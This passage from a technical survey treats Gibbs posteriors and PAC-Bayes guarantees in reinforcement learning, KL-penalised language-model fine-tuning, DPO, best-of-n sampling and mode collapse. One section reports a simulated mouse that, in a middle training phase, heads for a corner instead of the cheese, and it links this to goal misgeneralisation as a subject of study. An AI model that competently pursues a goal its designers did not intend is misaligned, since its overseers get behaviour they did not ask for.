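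The condition removes sampling noise from the estimated regret of an optimal policy. Such a policy has an average shortfall of zero, so if no shortfall is negative, every episode it can produce has a shortfall of zero, and its estimated regret is zero on any dataset. Without the condition, the estimated cumulative losses of two equally good policies could differ by an amount of order √n through luck alone. That difference would overwhelm the λ log n term, and luck would determine which policy received more posterior weight.

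For local minima that are not optimal, the theorem also requires that the mean squared difference between the weighted shortfalls of w and w₀ on an episode be at most a constant times the difference in their regret. Elliott and colleagues prove this for optimal policies but say it needs checking for other policies. This leaves a gap in the argument for stages, since the early, simple policies are not optimal. A version of the expansion that uses the true regret instead of the estimate does not need this condition.

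The proof also assumes that the recording policies converge to a suboptimal policy that could produce every possible episode. Data from an optimal policy contain no mistakes, so they can't be used to learn how much mistakes reduce the reward. But a successful training run approaches an optimal policy.

### A mouse, some cheese and three phases

Elliott and colleagues predict from the theorem that reinforcement learning by gradient descent should also move in jumps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. They tested this on a simulated mouse in an 11 × 11 grid of open cells surrounded by walls. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 1, reduced by 2% for each extra step. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes (about a third, according to one of the paper's captions) and in a random cell in the rest. They used a network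 with 15 convolutional layers as the policy and trained it with a basic policy-gradient algorithm on episodes it generated itself.

The network typically went through three phases, with long plateaus in regret separated by rapid drops. At each drop, the estimated λ rose sharply. The table gives the average estimate over 25 runs with different random seeds.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated λ (standard deviation) |
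|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when it lies on a shortest path there | 126 (47) |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

If training had stopped in phase 2, the mouse would have kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The reward function was correct, so the failure was not caused by a faulty reward.

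Several checks suggest that the estimate of λ contains information that the regret does not. In the 23 runs with all three phases, λ was not a linear function of regret (p = 0.0001). Within phase 3, λ slowly declined while the policy barely changed. The researchers also estimated λ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. These estimates were much noisier, but the transition between the two phases often still appeared as a spike or a sudden change of slope. The overall size of the network's weights rose steadily throughout training, without steps.

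The experiment cannot show that the posterior explains the training, because gradient descent does not sample from a Gibbs posterior. More capable policies might need more finely tuned parameters under many theories of learning. For the 25 runs, the researchers also chose the settings that most often produced both transitions. When rewards lost only 1% per step and the cheese was in the corner less often, training skipped phase 2.

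The timing also fits poorly if we count each training episode as one data point. The estimated λ differs by 98 between phases 1 and 2. Suppose the regret per episode differs by only 0.01, which is cautious because the mouse in phase 1 wastes several moves against the walls in a typical corner episode. With η = 1, the posterior should then switch after about 114,000 episodes. Each training step used 9,600 episodes, so the switch should come after about 12 steps, but a formula that the researchers fitted to their runs gives about 990. The theory could still describe the order of the phases if many training episodes together counted as one data point, and Elliott and colleagues predict only the order.

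### A guaranteed value for treatment rules

The expansion describes where the posterior concentrates as data accumulate, but a doctor choosing a treatment rule after a finite trial needs to know how well that rule will work. The PAC-Bayes bounds used earlier to put an upper limit on a spam filter's future error rate can also give a lower limit on a policy's value.

In *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, Ishikawa and Tamano (2026) consider rules that assign each patient one of two treatments. The importance weight has a single factor because this is a one-step problem. If a patient received the treatment the rule recommends, the estimate divides their reward by the probability of receiving that treatment. Otherwise, the reward counts as zero. An adjustment based on predicted outcomes reduces the noise. Ishikawa and Tamano assume a known upper limit on how much the recorded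 reward may overstate the true benefit, and they subtract this limit from the reward before computing the estimate.

Write V(d) for the true value of rule d, between 0 and 1, and V̂(d) for its estimate from n patients. Let ε be a lower limit on every patient's probability of receiving either treatment. For any η fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution q over rules satisfies

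E_q[V(d)] ≥ E_q[V̂(d)] − K × [(KL(q ‖ π₀) + log(1/δ))/(ηn) + η/8], where K = 2/ε − 1.

As with the earlier bound, the distribution that gives the best guarantee is a Gibbs posterior:

q(d) = π₀(d) exp(ηn V̂(d)/K) / Z.

Someone who wants the best guaranteed value for a given η therefore arrives at exponential weights without treating them as beliefs or assuming coherence.

The factor K is the range of one patient's contribution to the estimate. Uneven treatment probabilities increase K, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, KL(q ‖ π₀) + log(1/δ) is 8, and η = 0.08, so the term in square brackets is 0.02. If a coin toss assigned the treatments, K is 3 and the guarantee is 0.06 below the estimated value. If some patients had only a 10% chance of one treatment, K is 19 and the guarantee is 0.38 below the estimated value, which makes it nearly useless on a scale from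 0 to 1. Raising K from 3 to 19 also divides the exponent in the posterior by more than six, so the posterior stays much closer to the prior.

Ishikawa and Tamano also prove a related bound that holds for all values of η at once, so an analyst can choose η using the same data. With 10,000 patients, this adds about 4.8 to the figure of 8.

In simulations where the recorded reward was most misleading for vulnerable patients, the method kept regret low as the overstatement grew, while a version without the subtraction got much worse. The simulator supplied correct limits on the overstatement, but a hospital would have to work these out itself.

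The method helped less on real data. Ishikawa and Tamano used a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients with acute kidney injury to an electronic alert for their doctors or to usual care. The reward combined survival, avoiding dialysis and avoiding further kidney damage, and allowed for disagreement about how much each should count. Over 30 random splits of the data, the learned rule alerted doctors for half the patients and had an estimated value of 0.904. Never alerting scored 0.905 and always alerting scored 0.900, each with a standard error of 0.001. The learned rule also averaged over the posterior, while the theorem covers a rule drawn at random from it. They leave the difference in value between the two as an open problem.

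### Episodes with many dependent steps

When an episode has many steps, each state depends on the one before, so the steps are not independent data points. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, allow for this through the mixing time t_mix, roughly the number of steps before the process forgets where it started. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a discount factor γ multiplies the value of each successive reward, and there are n episodes of length H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true return under any q is no more than

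R_max √[t_mix (KL(q ‖ π₀) + log(√2/δ)) (1 − γ^(2H)) / (n(1 − γ²))]

below its importance-weighted estimate. Earlier bounds of this kind required a number of episodes that grew as (1 − γ)⁻⁴, and this one reduces the growth to (1 − γ)⁻¹. At γ = 0.99, those factors are 100 million and 100.

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the largest possible return is 100. For 1,000 long episodes, a KL divergence of 10 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 2.6 below the estimate if the mixing time is 10 steps, and 26 below if it is 1,000 steps. The theorem treats separate episodes as independent, so one could instead count each episode as a single data point and apply the basic PAC-Bayes bound, which gives a margin of about 8. In this example, the new bound is tighter only when the mixing time is less than about 100 steps.

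The bound also assumes that weighted rewards stay within the original range, which in practice requires capping large importance weights. Since rewards are nonnegative, a cap can only lower the expected estimate of the return, so the guarantee remains valid but becomes more pessimistic. The same cap would make an estimate of regret more optimistic, because lowering the weight on a large shortfall makes a bad policy look better.

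Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. For a fixed weight on the KL term, a Gibbs posterior would minimise their training objective, but they use a Gaussian distribution over the network's parameters because it is easier to handle. Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm collects new episodes, updates the Gaussian and recalculates the guaranteed return. On four simulated robots, it performed about as well as ordinary soft actor-critic. The guarantees tightened as the policies improved, and on one robot they became informative within 100,000 steps.

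These guarantees depend on an estimate of the mixing time, which the algorithm obtains from how quickly correlations between successive rewards fade. An estimate that is too low makes the guarantees tighter than they should be, so Zitouni and colleagues start from a high value and never let the estimate fall during training. When they fixed the mixing time at values between 1 and 1,000 on one robot, larger values gave looser guarantees that were still informative.

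### Language models with verifiable rewards

Researchers who tune language models to solve mathematics or programming problems can avoid the difficulty of using another policy's data. A program can check any answer, so they can run the tuned model on the training problems and score its answers without importance weights. However, the model may have overfitted to those problems, and most guarantees are vacuous for models with billions of parameters, meaning that they are no stronger than what is already obvious.

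Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained the first useful guarantees for billion-parameter models trained this way. Their hypothesis is the change that training makes to the model's parameters. The prior gives higher probability to changes with shorter descriptions, roughly halving the probability for each extra bit. They put all the probability on one hypothesis, so this is not a Gibbs posterior, and a shorter description means a smaller KL divergence. If the change takes C bits to describe, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems is the accuracy on n training problems minus

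(1 + 1/√k) √[(C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ))/(2n)],

where k is the number of answers generated for each problem.

The proof has to handle randomness in the model's answers as well as in the choice of problems. A model normally draws each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution that depends on its parameters. An equivalent method is to add random noise from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel, to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the parameters. Because the noise does not depend on the parameters, standard inequalities for independent data apply.

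The remaining task is to make C small without losing much accuracy. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The bound does not depend on how the hypothesis was found, so the teacher's complexity does not loosen it. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Training the small set of numbers by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the guarantee by 15% on average.

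| Domain | Training problems |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 |
| Programming | 504,885 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 |
| Translating questions into database queries | 2,544,390 |

Across these domains, the guarantees at δ = 0.05 were 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. For the three smaller datasets, the penalty for generalising to new problems was 7 to 8 points. By the formula, this corresponds to a change of about 7,000 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. A change 14,796 times as long would give a penalty of about 900 points, and since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the guarantee would be uninformative.

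The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems, and it does not show what skill the student gained. In at least two of the domains, an answer counted as correct only if it used the required format, so part of the improvement over the original model could come from learning the format. The more accurate teacher has no useful guarantee of its own, and Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown whether much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

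## Reweighting a language model's outputs by reward

Fine-tuning on rewards changes how probable a language model makes each possible answer, so a single answer y to a prompt can serve as the hypothesis. The prior is then the reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and the target is the Gibbs posterior

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The weight π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) of one answer is easy to compute, but Z is the sum of the weights of all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Z is also the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's answers, and at small β very rare answers can dominate that average. Suppose one in a million of the reference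 model's answers has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At β = 0.05 the rare answers contribute 99.8% of Z, yet a sample of 1,000 answers has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them.

Knowing Z would not be enough to generate text from the target. A language model picks one token at a time, and the target's probability for the next token depends on the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's possible completions of the answer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, derive these next-token probabilities for a Markov chain whose reward is a sum of terms for neighbouring tokens. Working backwards from the last token then computes all the averages efficiently. A reward for a whole answer, such as whether a proof is correct, does not split into such terms. Engineers therefore either train a model to approximate the target or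 draw several answers from the reference model and select one.

### Training on reward minus a KL penalty

The usual method gives each sampled answer the score

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π is the model in training. The average of the log-ratio over π's own answers is KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the average score is the KL-penalised objective. A policy-gradient algorithm samples answers from π and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to how far its score exceeds a baseline, such as the average score of other answers to the same prompt. Z appears nowhere in the calculation. If π reaches the target, every answer has the same score, β log Z, so no answer beats the baseline and the updates average to zero.

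Many programs instead leave the penalty out of the score, add an estimate of it to the training loss, and differentiate that loss automatically. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this usually produces the wrong gradient. The policy π affects KL(π ‖ π_ref) both by determining which answers are sampled and by appearing in the log-ratio. Automatic differentiation accounts only for the second effect, because it treats the sampled answers as fixed. The derivative of the log-ratio is the gradient of log π(y), which averages to zero over π's answers because probabilities add to one. A penalty coded this way therefore adds noise to training without pulling π towards the reference, whatever the value of β.

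A popular alternative estimates the divergence by

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1.

The added terms average to zero and usually make the estimate less noisy. But the gradient of the estimate is, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has the two distributions swapped. Common implementations of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, use this penalty. Combining the swapped penalty with a reward gives a different optimum, βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add to one. In the earlier three-hypothesis example, this optimum gave the worst hypothesis twice the probability that the Gibbs posterior gave it.

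Half the square of the log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct. Putting the plain log-ratio in the score also gives the correct gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two estimators in two positions by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Position | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
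|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | score | correct | stable |
| Log-ratio | loss | none | often unstable |
| Log-ratio with added terms | score | correct penalty minus the swapped one | collapsed |
| Log-ratio with added terms | loss | swapped penalty at each token | stable |

For a single choice, the third row amounts to a penalty of KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can be negative. Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability and the model puts 99% on one of them. The correct divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is 0.64, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 1.61, so the intended penalty becomes a bonus of 0.98β for moving away from the reference. The bonus grows without limit as the model's probability for the other answer approaches zero.

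Of the two stable versions, the one with the correct penalty performed better. At β = 0.05, its scores with Qwen2.5-7B were on average 6% higher than the other's, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training domain. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). Tang and Munos found hardly any difference when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but they compared training rewards at equal KL divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared test scores at equal β. The two divergences are almost equal near the reference, so the choice matters more when the model has to move far from it. Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them, and the swapped version made little progress.

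Differentiating the penalty separately at each token of an answer is also a mistake, because each token affects which tokens follow, and so affects the later log-ratios. The correct gradient multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. In the imitation experiment, gradients that included these later effects reduced the divergence faster. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise differently, by using the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. This requires a sum over the vocabulary but not over all texts.

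### Training without the penalty

Some researchers drop the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. If a verifier scores answers 0 or 1, all distributions over correct answers then have the same expected reward, and the details of training determine which one the model learns.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised model with one adjustable score per outcome and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, the log-odds of outcome i over outcome j change at the rate

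pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. If two correct outcomes have equal rewards, the more probable one therefore gains faster. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 20% and 10% for two correct answers and 70% for a wrong one. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the odds between the correct answers have risen from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. When it has fallen to 0.1%, they are about 43 to 1.

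This collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm and on regularisation, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as independent of both. A natural-gradient method, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, would keep the odds at 2 to 1. In the same idealised model, a correct KL penalty of any strength makes 2 to 1 the end point again, although the pull towards it is weak when β is tiny.

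Their remedy divides each answer's reward by the share of the sampled group that has the same outcome. Outcomes then settle at probabilities proportional to their rewards. This reduced the distance to that distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four dimensions. The method needs outcomes that recur within a group. If every sampled essay is different, each has the same share, and dividing by it leaves their relative rewards unchanged.

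In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, a weaker penalty gave higher scores across values of β from 1 down to 0.05. This matches the target, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 500 million at β = 0.05. The penalty did help when training was asynchronous, meaning that older versions of the model had written the answers used for each update. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while both forms of the penalty that had been stable before remained stable. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap in scores.

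### Direct preference optimisation

When the feedback consists of comparisons, training can skip both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts by solving the target's formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Under the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so β log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With τ = 1 and σ for the logistic function, what remains is

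P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b))).

Every quantity on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO replaces π* with the model in training and minimises the average negative log-probability of the recorded choices. The model's own log-ratios therefore replace a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality, because any reward function can be shifted by a constant for each prompt so that Z equals one, and such shifts affect neither the choices nor the target.

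Fitting a modest preference exactly can require a very large change in the model. If judges prefer a to b 73% of the time, the reward difference is 1, assuming τ = 1. At β = 0.1, the model must then multiply the reference odds of a over b by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The target also depends on the assumed τ, because comparisons reveal only r/τ. If the judges' true τ is 2, DPO run at β = 0.1 with τ assumed to be 1 has the target for β = 0.2.

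Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size is proportional to the probability the current model gives to the wrong choice, so a pair the model orders correctly with 95% confidence counts for one nineteenth as much as one it orders wrongly with 95% confidence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

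The derivation is exact for the optimal policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that DPO approximates this policy with a trainable network, which may be far from the target even when the loss on the recorded pairs is low. Suppose the reference gives answers a and b a probability of 10% each. Changing these to 20% and 5% makes a four times as probable as b, but so does changing them to 4% and 1%. Both changes give the same loss, although the second leaves 95% of the probability on answers that no judge compared. With enough varied comparisons, the loss would constrain those answers too.

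When people always choose one answer over another, a larger difference in reward always fits their choices better. DPO has no separate penalty to stop the preferred answer's odds from growing, whatever the value of β, so in practice the number of training steps and the flexibility of the network determine how far the model moves.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to improve answers is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. It draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward.

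When repeated answers and ties are negligible, the divergence from the reference follows from ranks alone. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer. The highest of n such values has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and because log u averages −1/n there, it equals

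log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treat it as exact. If the reference model answers yes or no with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16 and δ = one in a million, that is about 0.0005 nats, so the formula is safe to use for long answers but can be badly wrong for short ones.

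They also show that a best-of-n answer beats a fresh answer from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This bound is the chance that the best of n + 1 random answers is among the first n, and it reaches 94% at n = 16. Samples beyond that can still raise the reward but barely change the win rate.

Selecting among whole answers becomes inefficient as answers get longer. Suppose an answer has 20 independent parts, each good with probability one half. The best of four answers has about 12 good parts. Choosing the best of four candidates for each part separately generates the same amount of text and gives almost 19 good parts. Selecting block by block lies between these extremes, and Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with n ten times smaller. It requires a way to score unfinished answers.

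### How close best-of-n comes to the target

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, while the Gibbs target also depends on their sizes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example where this matters, with three possible answers that have reference probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The table compares best-of-four with the Gibbs target that has the same divergence from the reference, 0.42 nats.

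| Distribution | Poor answer | Middling answer | Good answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-four | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Gibbs target, β = 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Best-of-four more than doubles the probability of the middling answer, which ranks above the most common answer but is hardly better. At the same divergence, the target raises the probability of the good answer instead. In this example, plain best-of-n does not come close to the best achievable trade-off until n is about 50.

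*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a small change that takes the sizes into account. After drawing n answers, the method picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n and a very large one returns the reference distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the distribution Pₙ of the selected answer satisfies

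KL(π* ‖ Pₙ) ≤ (1/n) sinh²(1/(2β)),

where sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The error therefore shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n, and the paper also proves that no faster rate holds in general.

The constant grows rapidly as β shrinks, so the guarantee is weak for small β unless n is very large. At β = 0.5 and n = 16, the bound is 0.09 nats. Bringing it down to one nat takes more than 5,000 samples at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. With n = 1,000, a guarantee of 0.1 nats requires β to be at least 0.17. Some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable, because a method that only selects among samples cannot return an answer that was not sampled.

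Plain best-of-n can match the target exactly in special cases. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for distinct continuous rewards, this happens only if the shortfall from the highest possible reward has an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)β. In that case, selecting the smallest of n shortfalls has the same effect as tilting by reward. They also show that, for Markov sequences with additive rewards, the divergence between best-of-n and the target, divided by the number of tokens m, tends to zero as m grows when n = exp(mδ), where δ is the allowed divergence per token. This offers little practical reassurance, because the total divergence may still grow with m, and a 100-token answer at δ = 0.1 already requires about 22,000 samples.

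### When the target itself is narrow

Models fine-tuned on rewards often give less varied answers than the models they started from, which is called mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the target distribution π* is often narrow itself, in which case even perfect training would produce similar answers. Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence, since minimising KL(π ‖ π*) can lead a restricted model π to cover only part of its target.

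Their argument uses the odds between two answers. In the target, these are the reference odds times the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A trivial difference in reward between two good poems, or an error in the reward model's scores, can then almost eliminate one of them from the target.

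Equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds at every β, so weakening the KL penalty does not make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. Swapping the distributions in the penalty does not help either, because the resulting optimum also preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more probable. In one of the paper's simulations, two good answers had rewards of 1 and 0.75, but the better one was about 6.7 times less probable under the reference. The odds formula predicts that the two are equally probable at β = 0.13, and the trained policy's more probable answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

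*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that training with verifiers that score answers 0 or 1 often improves accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes to below the reference model's level. The exact target multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is greater than one, so any number of attempts drawn from it is at least as likely to include a correct answer as the same number drawn from the reference model. A trained model that falls below the reference model's level has therefore not reached the target, and the target's narrowness cannot fully explain the drop.

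### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that the target becomes broad. It first sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor z the good answer that is most probable under the reference. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

and the other rewards stay as they were. Multiplying π_ref(y) by the exponential of this reward divided by β gives π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good answer, so the target gives them all equal probability. The adjustment can be tiny. At β = 0.01, an answer fifteen times less probable than the anchor needs a bonus of only 0.027.

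In the first test, a three-billion-parameter model had to produce either 1 or 2 at random, and either number received a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs settled on a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. Most of the ordinary runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the original model, but a few settled on 2. The target also gives 1 the higher probability, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, and training dynamics must have contributed to the collapse.

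In the second test, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended conversations. They added MARA to the baseline method, RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. They measured the results on creative questions with a separate reward model and a count of the distinct kinds of answer.

| Method | Training reward | Reward from a separate model | Distinct kinds of answer |
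|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, swapped KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the separate reward and 0.25 for the number of kinds, so the improvement is reasonably clear with the swapped penalty but could be chance with the usual one. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve over RLOO by more than its error with either penalty, and it remained below the original model's.

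In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a strong existing method with the same number of evaluations. It did not clearly increase the number of structurally different families among them. This fits MARA's design, which equalises the probabilities of individual outputs regardless of how similar they are. A thousand rewordings of one essay would together receive a thousand times the probability of a single essay with a different idea. MARA also removes the reference model's influence among answers above the threshold, so the quality of those answers depends more on the reward being right.

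### A limited model at small β

Even with a broad target, a model may not give varied answers if it cannot represent that target. With a 0-or-1 reward, as β falls to zero, the target approaches the filtered reference, which is the reference distribution restricted to correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that this limit is hard for a language model to match. To give every correct answer the right probability, the model has to coordinate its choices at every token, whereas repeating one memorised answer is easy.

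The objective then favours memorisation. Comparing two policies, the one with the higher objective is the one with the larger value of

(probability of a correct answer)/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

As β shrinks, any fixed advantage in correctness eventually outweighs any finite difference in divergence. If the model can reach 99% correctness by repeating one answer but only 95% by giving many, repetition scores higher when β is small enough, even though the filtered reference would be better than both.

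The paper shows this in an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the reference produces a correct one about 35% of the time.

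| β | What the optimised model writes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | one sequence 37% of the time, the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | three sequences that repeat a single token, 97% of the time in total |
| 0.1 | one sequence, 97% of the time |
| 0.05 | one sequence, 99.3% of the time |

The filtered reference gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that the model drops. After training at small β, the model's total variation distance from the filtered reference, the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, is 0.67. The same limited model can reach about 0.37 with different parameters.

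Covering more of the correct answers lowers accuracy, however. Under another setting, which minimises KL(filtered reference ‖ π) and so penalises leaving out correct answers, the model is right only 39% of the time. Someone who needs one correct sequence would prefer the collapsed model, but it might not suit someone who plans to draw many sequences and check them.

The argument is qualitative, and the paper does not prove that large language models must collapse in this way. Collapse can also have causes other than limited capacity. A model given both previous tokens could represent the filtered reference exactly, but gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed at small β.

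A very small β is often unnecessary in any case. If the reference is correct with probability A and the target should be correct with probability μ, the required value satisfies

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A).

The target is correct 90% of the time at β = 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time, and at β = 0.46 if the reference succeeds half the time. Even if the reference solves a problem only once in a million attempts, β = 0.054 gives a target that is correct 99% of the time. Lowering β to 0.001 could add at most one percentage point to the target's accuracy on that problem. But among the policies a limited model can reach, it would give any small difference in correctness 54 times as much weight relative to their divergence from the reference.

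## Learning the target distribution while collecting feedback

The Gibbs target for a language model depends on a reward function, which the methods described so far fix or estimate before training. A learner can also learn the rewards during training, by trying outputs and getting feedback on them. It then has to produce good outputs while still learning which outputs are good.

### Exponential weights

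In an easier version of the problem, the learner sees the loss of every hypothesis after each round, including those it did not use. It starts from the prior. After round t, in which hypothesis h has loss ℓ_t(h), it updates its distribution by

q_new(h) = q_old(h) exp(−ηℓ_t(h)) / Σ_h′ q_old(h′) exp(−ηℓ_t(h′)).

This method is known as exponential weights. After t rounds, the learner's distribution is the Gibbs posterior for the cumulative loss L_t(h).

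Write Z_t for the normaliser of that posterior, with Z₀ = 1. The denominator in the update is then Z_t/Z_(t−1). Define the learner's mix loss in round t as −(1/η) log(Z_t/Z_(t−1)). In the sum over T rounds, every intermediate normaliser appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to −(1/η) log Z_T. Since Z_T is a sum of positive terms, it is at least π₀(h) exp(−ηL_T(h)) for any single hypothesis h. Therefore

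total mix loss ≤ L_T(h) + (1/η) log(1/π₀(h)).

The last term limits the learner's regret, which is its excess loss over the best hypothesis in hindsight. Suppose 150 weather models each give a daily probability of rain, and the learner averages them using its current weights. If η = 1 and the loss is minus the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, the mix loss is exactly the loss of the averaged forecast. With equal priors, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best model by at most log 150, or about 5.0, however many days it forecasts.

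The regret bound is larger for other losses. For example, if a learner must pick one of 150 spam filters at random for each email, its expected loss can exceed the mix loss by up to η/8 per round, by Hoeffding's inequality. Its regret is then at most (log 150)/η + ηT/8. Over 10,000 emails, the η that minimizes this bound is 0.063, and the learner is expected to make at most 158 more mistakes than the best single filter. The bound with the best η grows as √T, but it holds for any sequence of emails, even one that an adversary chose.

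### When the posterior is only approximate

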